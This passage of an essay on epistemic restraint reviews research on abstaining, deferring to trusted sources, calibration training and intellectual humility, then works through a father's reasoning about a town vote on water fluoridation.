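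People have reason to leave a decision to better-informed voters only if those voters roughly share their aims. Suppose a city votes on rent control, and the people who understand it best are mostly landlords. A tenant who abstains leaves the decision to people who may know exactly how the policy would hurt her and prefer it for that reason. If an expert picks the option that serves his own aims 80% of the time, but there is an even chance that he wants the opposite of what she wants, his vote will serve her only half the time, no better than a guess. McMurray's results suggest that many voters think their aims overlap, but some may be wrong.

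Instead of guessing or abstaining, the tenant can find a tenants' group that has studied the policy and vote as it recommends. In the committee of three, copying the engineer works as well as abstaining. When others are voting against the tenant's interests, copying a good source is better than abstaining, because her vote cancels one of theirs.

Advice to abstain would also affect some groups more than others. Feddersen and Pesendorfer cite an estimate that every four extra years of schooling make an American 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to vote. If less educated people took Brennan's advice, the gap in turnout would grow, and politicians would have less reason to care about them. Brennan can rightly reply that voting for a policy you don't understand may hurt you and people like you, but that is a better reason to find a trustworthy source than to abstain.

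The people who most need the advice are the least likely to take it. The students in Mexico City who seemed to act on hunches didn't think they were guessing. If modest people are the only ones who abstain, the electorate may become more confident without becoming better informed.

Julia Maskivker, a political theorist, argues in *The Duty to Vote* (2019) that citizens should inform themselves and vote, because they owe it to each other to help when helping is only a small burden. There is some evidence that people learn more when they have to vote. In Großer and Seebauer's experiment, members of groups of three bought a clue 47% of the time when voting was compulsory and 35% when it wasn't, and their groups were right 69% of the time rather than 62%. Groups of seven also bought more clues, but their decisions improved by so little that it could be chance. *Does mandatory voting lead to more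 informed voting?* found that compulsory voting led people to get more information when it was cheap, but made no significant difference when it cost more.

Information about a tax or a drug is rarely easy to get, so Maskivker's duty can't require citizens to work out the answer to every technical question on the ballot. It can more reasonably require them to pay attention to who a policy would affect and what those people say about it. That takes hours rather than weeks, and a citizen who has done it can still leave a question blank.

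Suppose the woman's town holds a referendum on spending millions to remove the solvent. She knows what the plan would cost her and how much a small risk matters to her, but not whether the equipment would work. If she finds engineers and toxicologists with no stake in the contract, she can vote as they recommend and admit that she is relying on them. If she finds none, she can leave that question blank and still vote for mayor. She should not vote out of alarm at the word "solvent", because thousands of her neighbours read the same word and their mistakes won't cancel out.

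## What does restraint look like in practice, and does it work?

Leaving a ballot question blank is easy, but most of the effort of holding back comes earlier, when people decide which questions to think about, whether to share what they have read, and how sure to be. Researchers have tested several ways to help people make these decisions better. Most of these methods produce modest immediate improvements, and few studies have checked whether the improvements last.

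### Choosing which questions to answer

The economist Robin Hanson once surprised people at a conference by saying that he had no opinions on abortion or gun control. In *Why Have Opinions?* on Overcoming Bias, he says you might want an opinion because a decision depends on it, because you want something to say in conversation, because you will research the subject, or because you are exploring subjects to research later. Hanson didn't expect to work on abortion or gun control, so he was left mostly with the social reason. He gives that little weight because people reward interesting or loyal opinions more than true ones in conversation.

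He has since advised people to halve the number of opinions they hold and to rely on others in areas where they themselves lack special expertise. Saint-Andre, in *Holding Fewer Opinions*, mostly agrees but worries that this hands authority to experts, who have made serious mistakes. That worry applies only when you need an answer. If you have no decision to make about interest rates, you need neither the experts' opinion nor your own.

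The programmer David MacIver, in *The art of not having opinions*, suggests asking whether it is useful to have an opinion and whether you could tell if it was wrong. If the answer to either is no, he thinks you should at least be less confident. Many opinions fail the second question. To tell if he was wrong, a man who is sure that a new bus lane has slowed the traffic would need journey times from before and after it opened, and he has probably only noticed the bad days.

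Some of Hanson's readers thought he was neglecting a duty. One argued on Overcoming Bias that everyone must oppose things that kill people, so having no opinion on gun violence means not caring about the victims. But people can care about the victims without knowing which laws would help. Another reader argued more convincingly that a group with no natural experts gets more ideas when many people discuss a question than when one person studies it and tells the rest what to think.

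Hanson's test also works badly for voters. A single vote almost never changes a result, so citizens who study only what affects their own decisions will rarely study public policy. If everyone did this, elections would go badly. But citizens can't study everything, and as another reader noted, they elect representatives partly to do it for them. It seems reasonable to expect voters to give some attention to the questions on their own ballots and to those where they know something most people don't.

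### Listing what you don't know

Someone who decides that a question deserves an answer can begin by writing down what information is missing. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) tested this with general-knowledge questions, measuring overconfidence as people's average confidence minus the percentage of questions they got right.

In one experiment, 254 people at a Californian university answered eight four-option questions. Some first wrote down two missing facts that would help them, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is" for a question about car engines. Others used an older method, writing two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right. Overconfidence was 23.5 percentage points in a group that did neither, 15.5 among those who listed unknowns and 17.2 among those who argued for another option.

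Only about half of the eight-point improvement from listing unknowns came from lower confidence. The rest came from more correct answers, which the researchers had not expected and which could be due to chance. In a clearer test, 250 people each answered ten questions normally and then ten more using one of the two methods. Listing unknowns cut average confidence from 67.8% to 62.8% while accuracy stayed about the same, so overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. It fell most on subjects where people had been too sure, such as the calories in food, and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that the method does more than make people less confident about everything, although the difference between the two kinds of subject was not quite statistically significant.

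The gains came within a single session, on trivia. The method also depends on people knowing enough to see what they are missing. The woman with solvent in her water could write "I don't know what dose is harmful". She might never think to ask whether the solvent evaporates in a hot shower, so that her family breathes it in as well as drinking it. Walters and colleagues call gaps like this unretrievable, because no prompt will bring them to mind. (Trying to explain how something works also exposes gaps, though it doesn't reliably moderate people's views.)

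### Pausing before passing it on

People often share a claim without considering whether it is true. In 2021 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported an experiment with 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to two unreliable right-wing sites. The researchers sent them a private message asking how accurate one unrelated headline was. Over the next day, the users shared news from somewhat more reliable sources.

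Pennycook and David Rand later pooled 20 of their team's experiments, with 26,863 participants. Prompts to think about accuracy reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10% compared with no prompt. When Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated an early experiment on COVID-19 headlines, they found no effect among the first 701 participants and a small effect once they had 1,583.

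The prompts help people use what they already know. Someone who stops to ask whether the Pope really endorsed a candidate will probably realise that he didn't. But a person who wonders whether a study really linked chocolate to cancer may still have no idea, and the pause then helps only if they treat not knowing as a reason not to share the claim.

### Looking up the source first

Professional fact-checkers quickly leave an unfamiliar website to find out who runs it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who called this lateral reading, watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students compare the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it in 2002. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, as did half of the historians and a fifth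 of the students. The others mostly stayed on the sites and judged them by features such as layout and references.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources, with 17,120 participants. Lateral reading had an average effect size of 0.55, so the average person who learned it did better than about 71% of those who hadn't. Three older approaches, which mostly involve studying documents closely, had effects of 0.35 to 0.42. The difference between lateral reading and the older approaches was not statistically significant.

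Results also varied widely from study to study. Fendt and colleagues would expect a new study of lateral reading to find an effect between −0.34 and 1.44, which implies that roughly one in ten such studies would find that the lessons did nothing or did harm. Across all approaches, lessons had a larger effect on how people searched (0.51) than on how well they judged which sources to believe (0.29). Some lessons took only 15 minutes, but longer courses in lateral reading tended to work better.

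Fact-checkers look up a source's reputation, but many people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments pasted the false headline into a search engine and found other sites repeating it. Someone who reads that the United States faces an "engineered famine" is better off searching for the site's name than for the phrase. This helps little when both sides of a dispute have respectable sources.

### Practising with probabilities

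In a ten-question quiz by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, people were right 60% of the time but 72% confident on average. They were overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. For example, 83% knew that Richard Thaler had won the 2017 Nobel prize in economics, but average confidence was 76%. The company's guide, *Stay calibrated* (2025), proposes calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy, as the standard for judging any attempt to improve people's decisions.

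The best evidence that people can become well calibrated comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency began in 2011. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections, treaties and wars, and the organisers scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and Minster, 2017) found that over three years the forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points. Those who had received training and worked in teams were overconfident by about 1 point.

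In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported on a forecasting tournament whose organisers assigned training at random. The training took about an hour and covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Trained forecasters were 6–11% more accurate than untrained ones in each of four years. This is among the most durable results for any method of this kind, though the forecasters had volunteered for the tournament and kept practising throughout it.

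Other training has smaller effects. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) combined 54 randomised trials of lessons on avoiding biases, with 10,941 participants, and found an average effect size of 0.26. The average person who took the lessons did better than about 60% of those who didn't.

Forecasters also have an advantage over people with opinions about taxes, because they soon find out whether they were right. An offer to bet is a quick substitute for that feedback. The economist Arnold Kling quotes Hanson as saying that when someone offers to bet against what you have just said, "you immediately start to wonder how you could be wrong". You can ask yourself the same question even when no one offers a bet.

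### Can people learn to be humbler?

Psychologists usually measure intellectual humility by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong".

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026), 200 Americans spent twelve minutes with a chatbot that explained intellectual humility and asked them to apply it to situations and think up their own examples. Another 200 talked to a chatbot about firefighters, health care or whether cats are better than dogs. Intellectual humility rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.07 in the second. The effect size was 0.46, and was still 0.41 two weeks later.

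That is unusually long-lasting, but the chatbot spent twelve minutes teaching the ideas that the questionnaire asked about. Participants may have learned which answers sounded good. About 14.5% of those who used the chatbot improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5% of the other group, so most people didn't clearly change. Nobody tested whether the participants were slower to form opinions afterwards.

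Other results are mixed. *Democracy needs Humility* (Knöchelmann, 2025) describes a comparison of five short methods with about 1,500 people in Germany. According to *Addressing Affective Polarization* (2024), an earlier summary of the project, only one worked, a text explaining that humility helps political discussion. People who read it were more willing to admit gaps in their knowledge of political topics, but no more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

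Discussion is a popular remedy, but it did not work in the largest test. *Does Collaborative Dialogue Increase Intellectual Humility About Ethics and Politics?* studied 1,740 adolescents. Some belonged to a programme built around respectful discussion of ethical and political questions, and in a separate randomised experiment others had almost an hour of such discussion. Neither made them intellectually humbler on measures based on questionnaires, behaviour or language.

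Two smaller interventions did better. *Motivating Open-Mindedness and Intellectual Humility in Adolescence* reports a randomised experiment with 392 high school students. Those who completed a five-minute exercise that appealed to their own values later read more about the opposing view. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it measures something the students did. In *Can reasoning make you humble?*, Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues found that just taking knowledge tests made people slightly humbler, and they replicated the result in a larger sample.

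Humility may also have costs. In *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health*, Dolan (2026) reports that people who value others' knowledge tend to be more satisfied with life, while people who dwell on their own intellectual flaws tend to have poorer mental health. These correlations don't show what causes what, but they are a reason to focus on what you don't know about a particular question rather than on your failings in general.

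### Holding a view provisionally

Sometimes a person needs a working answer before the question is settled. The man who gave up chocolate could have written this in a notebook:

*Chocolate noticeably raises the risk of cancer: 10%. I'm going by a cancer charity's summary and haven't read the studies. I'd go above 50% if a large review found a link. Check again in a year.*

Writing down a number stops him from treating "possible" as "probable". Naming in advance what would change his mind makes it harder to explain away a result he dislikes. The date and the written figure matter because he may later misremember how sure he was. The note makes clear that the view is the charity's, so his sister won't count him as a second source. If he had a different figure in mind before he read the summary, he could write that down too, as Benson-Tilsen recommends.

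A record takes a long time to become informative. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of 20 claims but is right only half the time. They will still get 11 or more right about 41% of the time, which wouldn't look alarming next to the 14 or so that a well-calibrated person would expect. Telling the two people apart reliably would take around 100 claims. Many claims about policy never get a clear answer, so a record is more useful for claims with a date attached, such as that a new road will open by June.

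In 2008 the forecaster Paul Saffo recommended a rival approach to uncertainty, "strong opinions, weakly held", which means reaching a conclusion quickly by intuition and then trying to prove yourself wrong. The second step is harder than the first. In Russo's experiments, people who merely leaned towards one restaurant began to see new information as favouring it. A strong opinion also misleads listeners, who can't tell how weakly the speaker holds it. Junior colleagues may keep quiet about their doubts if an engineer announces that a design will fail, but find it easier to speak up if she says she is 60% sure.

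Commoncog's *‘Strong Opinions, Weakly Held’ Doesn't Work That Well* argued against the slogan, but in April 2026 its author told readers to ignore the essay. The author now recommends committing early to an explanation, using it to decide what to look for, and noticing when something doesn't fit, which is what experts do according to the data-frame theory of the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. That may be good advice for a firefighter who has seen hundreds of fires and can recognise a strange one, but a newcomer to a subject who commits early won't recognise the facts that should change their mind.

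### Saying that you have no view

Silver and Shaw's experiments showed that a bare refusal to take sides looks like hidden disagreement, and that admitting you don't know enough wins back much of the lost trust. So it is better to say "I haven't found out whether the studies looked at the amount we'd be drinking, so I don't have a view yet. What convinced you?" than "I'd rather not get into it."

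The reply names a particular gap in knowledge, so it is harder to mistake for an excuse, and it shows interest in the question. Nobody has tested this exact wording, but Knöchelmann's experiments with 1,668 people support its general approach. Participants wanted to learn more about fictional people who admitted the limits of their knowledge on a divisive topic, and expected a better conversation with them.

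People who know part of the answer can also say that part, as in "I think it would save money, but I don't know whether it's safe."

Admitting ignorance is easier for some people than for others. Knöchelmann notes that people expect more humility from women and people of colour and react badly when they don't show it, and that a teacher may take a pupil's humility for incompetence. In five studies with 2,034 people, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found that people trusted scientists more when the scientists seemed intellectually humble. But Neuroscience News' *Public Trust in Scientists Grows with Intellectual Humility* reports mixed results when the researchers tested ways for scientists to express humility directly.

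### A town votes on fluoride

Suppose an American town is about to vote on adding fluoride to its drinking water to prevent tooth decay. A father of young children sees a post saying that fluoride lowers children's IQ. He has good reason to think about the claim, since he has a vote and his children will drink the water. He doesn't share the post, because he can't tell whether the claim holds for the amount the town would add.

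He writes down what he doesn't know: how much fluoride is already in the water, how much the town would add, what levels the IQ studies covered, and how much fluoridation still helps now that most toothpaste contains fluoride. He finds the first two in ten minutes, because American water companies must publish a yearly water quality report and the town has published its plan. The water has 0.2 milligrams per litre, and the town would raise this to 0.7, the level the US government has recommended since 2015.

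The post links to a group that campaigns against fluoridation, and the local dentists' association has a page in favour. He looks up both groups before reading either page closely and finds that each took its side long ago, so he turns to reviews by people who have assessed all the studies. He checks the reviewers' funding and qualifications, and whether separate teams agree, much as Goldman suggests.

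The most useful review on teeth is by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and was updated in October 2024. In studies from 1975 or earlier, starting fluoridation spared the average child about two decayed, missing or filled baby teeth. In later studies it spared about a quarter of a tooth, with a margin of error from a slight harm to a benefit of about half a tooth, and the reviewers had low certainty in this later figure. He accepts their conclusion that the benefit is probably small.

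The evidence is different for towns that already have fluoride and are thinking of stopping. Calgary, in Canada, stopped in 2011. Seven or eight years later, about 65% of its seven-year-olds had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55% in Edmonton, which had kept fluoride. The two cities may have differed in other ways too.

The US National Toxicology Program concluded in August 2024, with moderate confidence, that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre tend to have lower IQs. So the post is probably right about high doses, and the father can defer to the reviewers on that. But his town plans a level of about 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the program found too little evidence to say whether that has any effect.

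Researchers disagree about the lower dose. In January 2025, Kyla Taylor and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 74 studies, 45 of them from China, and rated 52 as having a high risk of bias. They found no clear link between fluoride and IQ when water contained less than 1.5 milligrams per litre, but they did find a link even at low levels of fluoride in urine, which also reflects sources such as toothpaste and tea. Later that year, John Robert Warren and colleagues reported that American students who grew up with recommended levels in their water did slightly better on school tests than those who didn't. But they estimated exposure from where the students lived and measured test scores rather than IQ.

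The father can't resolve this in an afternoon, and the specialists haven't either. He suspends judgement on whether 0.7 milligrams affects IQ.

Recent political decisions give him little evidence about what fluoride does to children, because politicians and voters weigh many things besides toxicology. In September 2024 a federal judge ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per liter posed an unreasonable risk under American law and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to act, though the judge said he was not concluding with certainty that it harms health. In 2025 Utah and then Florida became the first states to ban fluoridation, and Calgary brought it back after its residents voted for it. He still needs to check whether his own state has already settled the matter.

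He still has to decide how to vote. If the Cochrane estimate is right, 1,000 local children would have about 240 fewer bad teeth in total with fluoride. He decides he would vote for fluoridation if the chance of it lowering the average child's IQ by one point were below 15%. That threshold depends on his values, so no toxicologist can set it for him. But he puts the chance anywhere from 5% to 40%, so he still can't tell which way to vote.

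He could leave the question blank. Or he could ask a doctor who has followed the research, has no part in either campaign and shares his priorities, and vote as she recommends. Neighbours who have read the same reviews could vote without claiming to know what 0.7 milligrams does to IQ. One might vote yes because she sees children whose parents can't afford a dentist, and another might vote no because he thinks a town should not add anything to the water until its safety is clear.

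Whatever the result, the father can protect his children's teeth by making sure they brush with fluoride toothpaste. If someone asks him about the vote, he can say that he expects a small benefit for teeth, based on the Cochrane review, and doesn't know about IQ at this dose. He also notes what evidence would change his view. The EPA said in April 2025 that it would review the new research, so he checks whether it has finished. He would give even more weight to a large study that followed children from before birth in towns with 0.7 milligrams and compared them with similar children elsewhere. If such a study appears after the vote, the town can vote again.
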